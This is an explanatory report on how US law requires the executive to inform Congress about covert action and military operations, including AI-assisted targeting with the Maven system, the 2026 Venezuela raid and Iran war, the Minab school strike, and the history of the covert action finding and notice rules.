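# Reporting to legislatures on military and intelligence uses of AI

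## Why legislatures require reports, and how armed forces and spy agencies use AI

In national security law, reporting to a legislature means that a government must tell elected representatives about military and intelligence activity that it may keep from the public. In the United States, this duty covers covert action, hostilities, lethal raids, cyber operations and surveillance. Congress wrote most of these rules before anyone used artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose bombing targets, and few of them mention AI. US forces now use AI for that purpose on a large scale.

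The case for such duties is that Congress funds the armed forces and spy agencies and has the constitutional power to declare war, but the executive branch has the facts. On most subjects legislators can also learn from constituents, reporters and lawsuits, but secrecy closes off most of those sources. A senator voting on a secret program can often judge it only by what its managers choose to disclose, and a senator voting on a war relies on intelligence from an administration that may already want one. A legal duty to report takes away part of officials' choice over what to disclose. It also gives them a reason to think harder before acting, since they will have to explain themselves to someone outside the chain of command. Presidents of both parties have objected that telling more people leads to leaks, that some operations cannot wait, and that the Constitution makes the president commander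 in chief. Those objections help explain why many reporting laws include exceptions and limit reports to a few recipients.

A *notice* is a message to legislators about one event or decision, due by a deadline set in law. The *trigger* is the event from which the deadline is counted. A *periodic report* comes at fixed intervals and covers all activity of a given kind. US law on autonomous weapons requires both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The secretary of defense must tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The secretary must also send an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The annual report can show patterns that a notice of a single change cannot, but some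 of its information may be a year old when legislators read it.

Neither gives legislators a say in the decision. Consultation gives them a small one, because officials hear their views beforehand but remain free to ignore them. Requiring their consent is much stronger, because the executive cannot lawfully act until the legislature agrees. Even a consent requirement can lose its effect if nobody reports what the executive is doing in practice. Defense officials cannot formally close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office meant to help commanders avoid killing civilians, without congressional approval. Yet people who spoke to ProPublica said that it now exists mostly on paper, with no mission or budget.

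### Committees, secrecy and two bodies of law

Reports usually go to committees, not to all 535 members of Congress. The House and the Senate each have an intelligence committee, which oversees the spy agencies, and an armed services committee, which oversees the Defense Department and writes the annual defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The appropriations committees decide actual spending and, together with the armed services committees, make up the congressional defense committees. For some covert actions, the president may tell only the Gang of Eight: the four party leaders in Congress and the chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of the two intelligence committees.

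The executive branch decides what to classify. Members of Congress can see classified material because of their office, but many of their staff cannot. The rules of both chambers also limit what members may repeat, so a member who reads something alarming may have no lawful way to raise it with voters, or even with most colleagues. Agencies often split a report into a main text that may be public and a classified annex.

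The US Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject, also separates military law from intelligence law. Title 10 governs the armed forces, and Title 50 contains most of the law on intelligence, including the rules for covert action. Lawyers use the title numbers as shorthand. Agencies report "Title 10" operations mainly to the armed services committees and "Title 50" activities mainly to the intelligence committees. AI software doesn't fit this division well. Futurism, relaying the New York Times, attributes the main US targeting platform to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department. The military uses that platform to plan strikes. Which committee hears about a given use can depend on the legal label officials give it.

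### Where AI enters targeting

Much of the public argument about military AI concerns *autonomous weapon systems*, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. But the public record of 2026 mostly concerns *AI decision-support systems*, which find, rank or recommend targets or courses of action for people to decide on. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that there was no public indication of a leading AI model running inside a US autonomous weapon.

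The most important decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, launched by the Pentagon in 2017. According to Democracy Now!, Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter of protest, and the data company Palantir took over. Public knowledge of Maven's role in strikes has lagged by years. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts that the military used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, but that this became public only in a March 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, the first public official statement tying individual strikes to Maven came in 2024, when a technology officer at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, spoke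 to Bloomberg.

A strike starts with *collection*, in which satellites, drones and intercepts bring in more material than analysts can look at. The next stage is *detection*, where software has been used longest. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told ABC News that around 2019 a model could look at drone imagery and count 20 people (Lee 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). He said a current model can also detect that none of them were there the day before, describe their weapons and nearly write the first draft of the intelligence report. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow, according to Just Security.

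The next steps are *target nomination*, in which someone proposes a place or person as a possible target, and *ranking*. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). To help choose a weapon, a step called *weapon pairing*, the software checks which aircraft or artillery are in range and recommends one. Planners do all this by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

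People are formally in charge of the remaining steps. In *legal review*, a military lawyer assesses whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander decides on *approval*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also describes target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence. After the *strike*, analysts carry out *damage assessment*, in which they work out what the weapon hit and whether to strike again. Image-recognition software can help with this too, but finding out whether civilians died requires staff. ProPublica reports that Central Command's ten-person civilian-harm team had shrunk to one, and that "a handful" of posts had been refilled to help with the Iran campaign.

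The value of human review depends on what information the reviewers receive. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*) that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another's work, whereas the reasoning behind an AI recommendation is almost impossible to follow. A commander who approves the final recommendation without seeing the data and assumptions behind it exercises little judgment. Allen, by contrast, thinks the current system protects effectively against misuse. There is little evidence on results. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of early military AI in Somalia for Airwars, found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm to civilians. Legislators learn little by asking whether a human approved a strike, because the answer will almost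 always be yes.

### The public record of 2026

The government does not say which AI systems it uses in war or exactly what they do, as a Carnegie Endowment interviewer complained to Manson. The following account draws on court papers, official remarks and press reports.

In January US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the forces had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in the raid. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic asked the Pentagon how it was using Claude, and officials worried that the company might object to some uses. The officials wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary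 Pete Hegseth then moved to have the company labeled a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A district court sided with it in March, but an appeals court ruled against it in April. The dispute was about which uses a supplier may forbid. The research service noted that Congress had passed no law on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability.

The war on Iran began the next day, February 28. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". Figures for the pace of the campaign come mainly through Just Security and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

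| Figure | Who states it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | O'Connor; also Just Security, from earlier reporting | Targets struck in the joint US-Israeli attack (O'Connor); targets the US selected (Just Security) |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in a sworn declaration of June 2026 that Just Security quotes | Targets of munitions deployed through Maven workflows to which Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed |
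| 13,000 targets in one month | O'Connor | Targets struck |
| 17,000 targets in 40 days | Airwars, as Just Security relays it | US and Israeli strikes together |

These numbers do not measure the same thing. For the first day alone, some accounts give the number of targets selected and others the number struck, while The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000. Some of the counts include Israeli strikes. The sworn declaration is the most specific official statement, and it became public because of a lawsuit against xAI.

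The figures also don't show how much of the tempo AI caused. Just Security says that nobody can definitively conclude that AI made it possible, though US commanders say that the tools let them act faster. The closest comparison is the report that 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what the military could process before Maven. That compares only processing capacity, but a bombing campaign is also limited by the aircraft and missiles in range, and on the opening day of a war commanders can use target lists that planners prepared long before. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

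### The school at Minab

At least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war, according to an Associated Press investigation cited in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from 156, the local prosecutor's figure, to more than 175.

The school building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. A preliminary military inquiry found that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, the New York Times reported in March. The Los Angeles Times later found that an analyst had flagged the changes at the site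 in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder. It is unclear whether anyone asked for the optional vetting. According to more recent reporting mentioned by Just Security, commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the United States had acted with "recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The US government rejects the mission's report.

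Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. In October, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's almost complete but unreleased investigation attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 elections at the earliest.

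Nobody has yet established in public that AI played a role at Minab. Bloomberg's account is the strongest sign that it did, but it rests on a document outsiders could not read. "Overreliance" is also vague. It could mean that software put the school on a list, or that officers trusted a list and skipped a check they would otherwise have made. Old data could have misled both people and software.

On March 12 more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school in Iran as a target. When reporters asked about AI's role, Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At a Senate hearing on April 30, Kirsten Gillibrand, a member of the armed services committee, told Hegseth that she had not yet heard him rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions. She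 said Americans were reading about the bombed schools in the newspaper. In July she and more than two dozen other senators, including the committee's top Democrat, Jack Reed, asked for a briefing and an unclassified account within a week. A Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

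Some of these legislators may have learned more in classified sessions, but their letters suggest that it was not enough. What did the law require the government to tell them about the raid, the war and the software used in both, and what did the government actually tell them?

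## Covert action: the president's written finding and notice to Congress

US law requires the president to sign a written decision authorizing a covert action and report it to Congress before the operation starts. This requirement is stricter than the rule for most secret military operations. According to Just Security's *Timeline of Vessel Strikes and Related Actions* (2025), President Trump confirmed on October 15, 2025 that he had authorized the CIA to conduct covert action in Venezuela, so the requirement already applied there when US forces seized Maduro.

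The rules are in sections 3091 to 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Under section 3091, the president must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities and promptly report any illegal ones, but does not need the committees' approval to begin an activity. Section 3092 applies the duty to agency heads for activities other than covert action. Section 3093 covers covert action. Congress wrote most of it in 1991, after earlier laws had failed to bring a series of operations to its attention.

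### What counts as covert action

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines a covert action as an activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" in which the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The activity itself can be public, so a widely reported explosion at a foreign port can still be a covert action if the government intends to hide its responsibility.

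The definition of covert action excludes traditional counterintelligence and operations whose primary purpose is to gather intelligence. It also excludes traditional diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities, routine support for them, and routine support for the open work of other US agencies abroad. Much depends on the word "traditional", which the statute does not define. A separate clause forbids covert action meant to influence US politics, policies, public opinion or media.

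Whether an operation needs the president's approval as covert action depends on its purpose and secrecy, not on the technology it uses. If the CIA used an AI system to choose the target of a secret sabotage operation, the operation would need approval. If analysts used the same system only to learn where someone lives, that would count as intelligence gathering.

### The written finding

The president approves a covert action in a *finding*, a determination that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. According to the State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, the National Security Council put the director of central intelligence in charge of psychological warfare in December 1947 and treated covert action as a matter for the executive branch alone. No law required a finding until almost three decades later.

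A few senior members of Congress learned in 1948 that the CIA would support noncommunist parties in Italy's election. According to *The Agency and the Hill*, the CIA's own history of its relations with Congress, no known document proves that the agency's overseers in Congress were formally briefed on any specific operation between then and the spring of 1961, a period that includes the coups it organized in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. The history concludes that at least some leaders were probably told informally. It also says senior members kept urging the agency to do more covert action, so the lack of a record may have suited both sides.

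That arrangement broke down after the press exposed CIA operations in Southeast Asia and the agency's surveillance of antiwar activists at home. In December 1974 President Ford signed the Hughes-Ryan amendment. It barred spending on a covert action until the president had issued a finding that described the operation and called it important to national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022). This requirement made it hard for a president to claim that subordinates had acted alone.

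Hughes-Ryan did not require the finding to be in writing, however, which mattered when the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran. In November 1985 the CIA helped ship missiles there before President Reagan had signed any finding. In December he signed one that purported to approve the shipment retroactively.

Section 3093 now rules out both practices. A finding must be in writing. In an emergency the president may decide first, but officials must record the decision at the time and produce a written finding within 48 hours. That deadline does not apply to notifying Congress. Outside such emergencies, a finding cannot approve anything that has already happened, and it can never authorize a breach of the Constitution or a statute. It must name every agency with a significant role and state whether outside parties, such as a foreign government, will take a significant part. Section 3094 bars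 any agency from spending money on a covert action until the finding exists.

The statute's description of third parties excludes government contractors, so a finding would not have to name a company that supplies an AI model under contract, or mention the model.

### Notice before the operation starts

Under Hughes-Ryan, the president had to notify as many as eight committees. In 1980 Congress reduced that to the two intelligence committees, a change the CIA favored because fewer people would hear its secrets. The Senate committee had been working on a full legal charter for the spy agencies. According to the committee, Congress set the charter aside in the middle of that year. The 1980 Act was far narrower.

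The current law requires the president to report a finding to both committees in writing "as soon as possible" after approving it and before the operation begins. If the president determines that extraordinary circumstances make it essential to limit access, the report may go to eight congressional leaders instead. The agencies must keep the committees informed as the operation proceeds, including about significant failures, and hand over material that either committee requests. Since 2010 the law has specified that this material includes the legal basis for the operation. All of this is subject to "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters", which leaves officials considerable room to withhold details.

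### Late notice "in a timely fashion"

If the president tells nobody in Congress about a covert action beforehand, Section 3093 requires the president to "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the lack of prior notice. The statute sets no deadline in days.

The phrase was also in the 1980 Act. In April of that year President Carter had sent troops to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling Congress first. His counsel, Lloyd Cutler, later said Carter had planned to brief key lawmakers only once the mission was under way, according to *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway*. Cutler described the new wording as a backup for cases when a president failed to give the prior notice Congress wanted.

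During the debates, legislators tried to clarify what "timely" notice meant. Senator Jacob Javits asked on what grounds a president could keep an operation from both the committees and the leaders. Senator Walter Huddleston, the bill's manager, answered that a president might claim constitutional authority to withhold *prior* notice but could not claim "the identical authority to withhold timely notice". In the House, Edward Boland, the intelligence committee's chairman, said that the president "must always give at least timely notice". Neither Huddleston nor Boland specified a number of days.

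On January 17, 1986, President Reagan signed a finding that authorized the secret transfer of missiles to Iran. Congress did not learn of it until press reports exposed the arms sales that November. In December, the Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986), by Assistant Attorney General Charles Cooper, defended the delay.

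Cooper began with the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. In *Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case about an arms embargo, the Supreme Court had called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. Cooper inferred that secret diplomacy and intelligence operations are central to presidential power, and that any statute touching them should leave the president as much discretion as its words allow. He considered "timely" vague, whereas elsewhere in the same law Congress had used "fully and currently informed", which the Senate committee took to mean notice without delay. He argued that because a leak halfway through an operation can do as much damage as a leak before it, permission to withhold prior notice would be worthless if the president had to report while the operation was still running. On this reading, notice is timely as soon as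 the president judges that telling the committees will not interfere with the operation's success, which left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell them.

The argument about leaks has some force, but the conclusion removes any practical limit on delay, since an operation that drags on for years without succeeding might never become reportable. Cooper made the problem worse by adding that several related operations could count as a single undertaking. He quoted Huddleston's answer to Javits as support, although it was plainly meant to deny presidents the freedom over late notice that they claimed over prior notice. Carter's CIA director had testified in 1980 that Congress should generally be told about long operations at the start. Cooper replied that the director had said only "generally" and was discussing a bill that never passed. He acknowledged that critics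 treated the broad language in *Curtiss-Wright* as nonbinding because Congress had authorized the president's action in that case. In a footnote, he conceded that he had written under urgent time pressure and had not covered all the arguments on both sides.

Cutler responded that the law "gave the president a little leeway, but certainly not 12 or 18 months". In November 1987 the congressional committees that investigated the affair held Reagan accountable for subverting the rule of law, according to *Covert action questioned*, a press report on their findings. Some members then tried to replace the vague phrase with a fixed limit, which presidents resisted. The members wanted notice before every operation or, in emergencies, within 48 hours of its start, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action*.

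In a letter of October 30, 1989 to the chairman of the Senate committee, President George H.W. Bush said he expected to give prior notice in almost every case and otherwise to report "within a few days" (The White House, 1989). He would base any longer delay on his powers under the Constitution. This was a large retreat from Cooper's position in practice, but the promise committed only Bush, and he did not give up any of the legal claim.

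In 1990 Bush became the first president to veto an intelligence authorization bill. He signed a nearly identical one ten months later, on August 14, 1991, according to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*. The 1991 Act put the written finding and the current definition of covert action into law. It also dropped a 1980 phrase that had made the reporting duty subject to the president's constitutional authorities, so the reporting provisions of section 3093 no longer contain that qualification. But Congress kept the phrase "in a timely fashion" and set no deadline. A president can still claim that the Constitution permits him to delay notice longer, and any administration can still adopt Cooper's reading of the phrase.

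The ban on spending does not guarantee notice to Congress either. It requires only that the president has issued a finding, and a finding locked in a White House safe meets that condition. The law is stricter about the CIA's contingency reserve, because the agency must notify the committees before using it. Cooper argued that the president could withhold that notice too, although he admitted that a literal reading of the law suggested otherwise.

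### When an approved operation changes

A finding can cover years of activity, and Congress may approve of an operation when it first hears of it but not of what it later becomes. That happened in Nicaragua, where the CIA supported the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government. In December 1982 Congress passed the Boland Amendment, which prohibited spending "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". The following month Senator Patrick Leahy visited the region with committee staff. He found that the program had grown beyond what the committee understood it to be, and that officials were unsure of its aims, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1985).

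The committee then refused to approve more money until the president set out his objectives in a new finding. The CIA director, William Casey, brought the committee an outline in August 1983. Members told him it was too broad and ambitious. Officials revised it, and the committee received the signed finding in September.

In 1984, the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbors. The committee concluded that Casey had not adequately notified it in advance, although one member, Jake Garn, disagreed. Mining the ports of a country with which the United States was not at war was more serious than training rebels, but officials could treat it as one more step in a program that already had a finding.

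On June 6, 1984, Casey signed an agreement to give prior notice of new operations and of those within existing programs. A 1986 addendum required notice when the government was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time in an ongoing operation. Casey reportedly accepted it several months after Reagan had signed the secret Iran finding, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Casey was concealing an arms delivery from the committee while negotiating the notice rules with it.

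Congress later put the duty into the statute. The president must now give written notice of any "significant change" in a covert action and of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. Since 2010 the law has listed factors for the president to consider, including a significant risk of loss of life, a need for expanded authority, high cost and likely damage to diplomatic relations if the activity became public. The method of choosing targets is not on the list. If the CIA replaced analysts with software in an approved program of lethal strikes, the cost or added danger might make the change significant enough to require notice, but the switch to software alone would not.

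### Placing an operation under military command

The exception for "traditional military activities" allows the executive to carry out some secret operations without a finding. The statute does not define the term, but the legislators who negotiated the final 1991 bill explained it in their conference report, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). Under their explanation, military personnel must carry out the activity under the direction and control of a US military commander, and it must precede and relate to hostilities that are under way or anticipated. The US role in the *overall* operation must also be apparent, or the government must intend to acknowledge it.

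The individual act can therefore remain secret forever. Suppose commandos sabotage a radar station the night before an openly declared bombing campaign, and the government never admits it. The president needs no finding if the commandos answer to a military commander, but would normally need one if CIA officers did the same thing under the agency's own command. Hostilities count as "anticipated" once top civilian leaders have approved operational planning for them, so the exception can apply before any fighting starts.

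Such an exception makes sense because armies at war constantly deceive, infiltrate and sabotage, and a president could not sign a finding for every ambush. But labeling an activity military sends reports about it to different committees and usually delays them. The defense committees do not typically get prior notice when a sensitive activity supports a larger operation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023).

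The Pentagon has stretched this category with its own term, *operational preparation of the environment*, for activity in a place where it may later need to fight. This can include close-up reconnaissance and secret intelligence gathering. Congress has complained that the military overuses the label and so avoids oversight by the intelligence committees, while the defense committees may not examine the activity closely either. The Pentagon can conduct covert action under a finding, and some of the less routine support that others give to military operations also requires one. The difficulty is that the executive branch first decides, in secret, which category an activity belongs to.

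This exception matters more for AI targeting than any other part of the statute. Commanders used Maven in Iran during a war the government had openly acknowledged, so Section 3093 did not entitle the intelligence committees to advance notice of its use there, even though an intelligence agency reportedly runs the platform.

### When notice changed an operation

Committees cannot veto a covert action, but they can make it hard to continue. L. Britt Snider, a former CIA inspector general quoted in the 2018 Congressional Research Service paper, explains that an operation lasting more than a year needs the committees' support for its funding, and that if it ends in disaster, the administration will want to have had Congress on board. Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, also argue that congressional attention constrains covert action.

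Suriname is the clearest example of an operation stopped before it began. In December 1982 Casey reportedly told both committees of a plan to overthrow its government, and the administration dropped the plan after heated opposition. The journalist Carl Bernstein reported this from unnamed congressional sources, and ABC Nightline (1983) discussed his report. The CIA declined to comment, and the State Department said that overthrowing Suriname's government was not US policy. If the sources were right, secret notice allowed the committees to stop an operation, as its supporters hope it will.

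Around the end of the Cold War, Congress put conditions on the CIA's lethal aid to rebels in Angola. The legislation provided for the United States and the Soviet Union to withdraw such aid together as Angola moved toward free elections. A senior US official later said that this had a positive effect on both sides, according to Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action*. The article is not a neutral source, because its writer directed the staff of the House subcommittee that helped write the bill.

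Nicaragua is a less clear success for congressional oversight. In October 1984 Congress suspended money for the program there until the end of the following February and required a new joint resolution to restart it. The Senate committee attributed the suspension partly to poor management of the program. But after losing the argument in the committees, Reagan administration officials violated Boland's restrictions by using proceeds from the Iran arms sales to buy military aid for the Contras, and they hid this from the committees.

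The committees had outside help on both Nicaragua and Angola. Newspapers were covering the Contra program, and Boland worked with the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. On Angola, two dissenting members of the House intelligence committee worked with the Africa subcommittee. Committee members often achieved less when they dealt with the agencies alone. Just Security lists their failure to challenge the CIA's heavy arming of radical Islamist groups in Afghanistan, to overcome the George W. Bush administration's refusals of information on interrogations, and to test the Obama administration's assumptions about Syrian rebels. Notice seems to give legislators the most influence when they can also find allies outside the intelligence committees.

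### Venezuela in 2025 and 2026

The BBC's *How CIA deployment gives Trump no 'limitations' on Venezuela action* called Trump's confirmation of the CIA authorization "a highly unusual admission". A New York Times story on WLRN (2025) noted that members of Congress who are briefed on a finding still cannot make it public.

The Intercept's *CIA Was Behind Venezuela Drone Strike, Source Says* (2025) reports that the CIA struck a port facility in Venezuela with a drone on December 24, the first known US attack on the country's territory. In a CNN report that Airwars reproduces, sources said that nobody was at the facility and that US special operations forces had provided intelligence support. *CIA behind strike at Venezuelan dock* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Connecticut Public, suggested that a CIA strike might face less scrutiny than a military one. That is plausible despite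 the stricter notice rule for covert action, because the military had been announcing its strikes on boats, so the public could debate them.

A drone strike on foreign soil fits several of the factors for a "significant undertaking". The committees or the eight leaders should therefore have received written notice beforehand, unless the original notice had already described the strike or Trump relied on the late-notice clause. Outsiders cannot check whether they did, because the statute requires the president to keep a record of which members received a finding or notice, and when, but not to publish it.

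The raid that captured Maduro came ten days later, on January 3, 2026. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said the eight leaders had received no advance notice, according to Semafor's *How Trump kept Republicans behind his Maduro campaign*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio agreed that the calls had come later. He tried to call Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, only after the raid had begun, and did not reach him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Warner, whom Rubio had briefed several times in the preceding months, declined to say whether the administration had misled Congress.

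The administration gave several reasons for not notifying Congress beforehand. Trump said that Congress "has a tendency to leak" (Michigan Public, 2026). Rubio said that the mission depended on conditions that officials had to check night after night, so they could not call legislators to say it might happen sometime in the next 15 days (The Washington Times, 2026). He also called it a law enforcement matter. In a redacted memo released on January 13, the Justice Department similarly treated the operation as an exercise of the president's power to arrest fugitives abroad and denied that it was war in the constitutional sense, according to *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026).

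Rubio's point about timing is weak as a general argument against prior notice, because legislators can learn from a finding that a president has approved a raid without learning the hour. The Obama administration briefed the eight leaders on events leading up to the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, according to Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid*. The legal argument is stronger, at least under section 3093. Trump announced the raid within hours, so it lacked the concealment that defines a covert action. Military troops carried it out, and the government described their purpose as an arrest. The administration could therefore argue that the raid itself needed no finding, whatever other laws required.

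The CIA's contribution is harder to classify. In September 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency's cyber operations had made the capture possible and helped special forces locate Maduro (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*). If that work was primarily meant to collect intelligence, it needed no finding, although section 3092 still required the agency to keep the committees informed. If the operators also secretly disrupted Venezuelan systems, the covert action rules might well have applied. The reported use of Claude in the raid created no separate duty under any of these sections.

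According to Caldwell (2026), the administration planned to brief the eight leaders and the top members of the armed services and foreign affairs committees on January 5, two days after the raid. By then Maduro was in US custody, and the lawmakers could no longer affect the decision.

The same question may soon arise over Cuba. On December 6, 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said that the people who planned and carried out the Venezuela operation were now working on matters related to Cuba, and he urged Cuba's leaders to avoid Maduro's fate (ABC Color, *Director de la CIA dice que los autores de operación contra Maduro*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) urged the new Congress to demand answers about the intelligence agencies. From January, Democratic majorities on the intelligence committees can request any finding on Cuba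 and ask when the president signed it.

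## Notice to eight leaders instead of the full intelligence committees

The CIA's director reportedly told both intelligence committees about the plan to overthrow Suriname's government, and their members objected strongly enough to stop it. A president can make such opposition much less likely by telling only eight leaders of Congress.

Section 3093 allows the president to notify eight congressional leaders instead of the full intelligence committees if the president determines that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States" make it essential to limit access to a finding. The Gang of Eight, as this group is known, consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the top member from each party on the two intelligence committees. The president may add other congressional leaders. In *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed*, a memorandum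 for the Congressional Research Service, Cumming (2006) found no definition of these circumstances in the law and concluded that the president seems to have sole discretion.

The legislators who negotiated the 1991 Act explained their intent in their conference report but not in the statute. They meant notice to only eight leaders for covert actions of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know about them, and they expected the executive branch to be equally strict about telling its own officials.

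The option to notify only eight leaders dates from 1980, when Congress responded to President Carter's secrecy about the hostage rescue attempt in Iran. *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012) reports that Birch Bayh, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was furious that nobody had told him beforehand. He suggested that a president worried about leaks could tell five or seven members, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Other members sympathized with Carter, including a senior Republican who said "To hell with the Congress" and argued that telling more people put more lives in danger.

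Bayh was comparing notice to a few members with notice to none. The law also lets a president tell only the eight leaders when he would otherwise have had to tell both committees, and most of the later disputes concern that use. The law's sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when the full committees should hear about an operation, under procedures the committees would write. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the committees' rules do not appear to contain any such procedures. Members who took part said the procedures in use came from the executive branch.

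Jane Harman, then the top Democrat on the House committee, complained to President George W. Bush in 2006 that leaders in these restricted briefings could not take notes, seek advice from their counsel or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired the committee, reportedly said that he could not bring lawyers or subject experts and that officials "called the shots". Section 3093 contains none of these prohibitions. Rollins and Lange found no provision that controls whether leaders may share what they hear with other committee members or with cleared staff, but the leaders have mostly complied with the restrictions.

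### The Gang of Four

For some secret programs that are not covert action, officials tell only the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. No statute or committee rule provides for these "Gang of Four" briefings. The custom is older than the committees, which Congress created in the mid-1970s. The early briefings were oral and often cursory.

Leaders once had some choice about whether to share the information. Bayh recalled that Carter told him certain things without telling the whole committee. Bayh and Barry Goldwater, the vice chairman, kept some of these to themselves and passed others on.

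Defenders of Gang of Four briefings rely on section 3092, which requires agencies to inform the committees but with the same "due regard" for secrecy as in the covert action rules. James Clapper, as nominee for director of national intelligence, said that this gave him latitude over how to bring a matter to the committees, but not over whether to do so. Leon Panetta, before he became CIA director, said he would try to agree with the leaders on when to brief the full committees. These are reasonable promises, but they depend on the official who makes them. A president who uses the Gang of Eight must make a formal determination and explain it, while nobody has to explain a Gang of Four briefing.

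The Congressional Research Service noted in 2023 that officials also give Gang of Eight notices about especially sensitive intelligence activities other than covert action, a use the statute does not address.

### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

In October 2001, President Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to monitor the international calls and emails of people inside the United States with suspected ties to al-Qaeda. CBS News reported that the agency did this without warrants. Officials first briefed the chairs and ranking members of the intelligence committees on October 25, 2001. By the NSA's later count, members of Congress and their staff received 17 briefings before the press exposed the program in December 2005.

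Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, attended a briefing on July 17, 2003, and wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day, according to Media Matters (2006). He wrote that the briefing had raised "profound oversight issues" and that he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney". He felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities, and regretted that the program's secrecy prevented him from seeking advice. He copied the letter by hand and released the copy after the program became public.

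Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, sharply criticized Rockefeller, saying he had no memory of him objecting at the many briefings they attended together. He also said Rockefeller had voiced support for the program to Cheney only two weeks earlier, according to The Washington Times (2005). Roberts said senators have tools for influencing the executive branch, and "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Peter Hoekstra, who chaired the House committee, later said he had once complained to Bush and got a policy changed.

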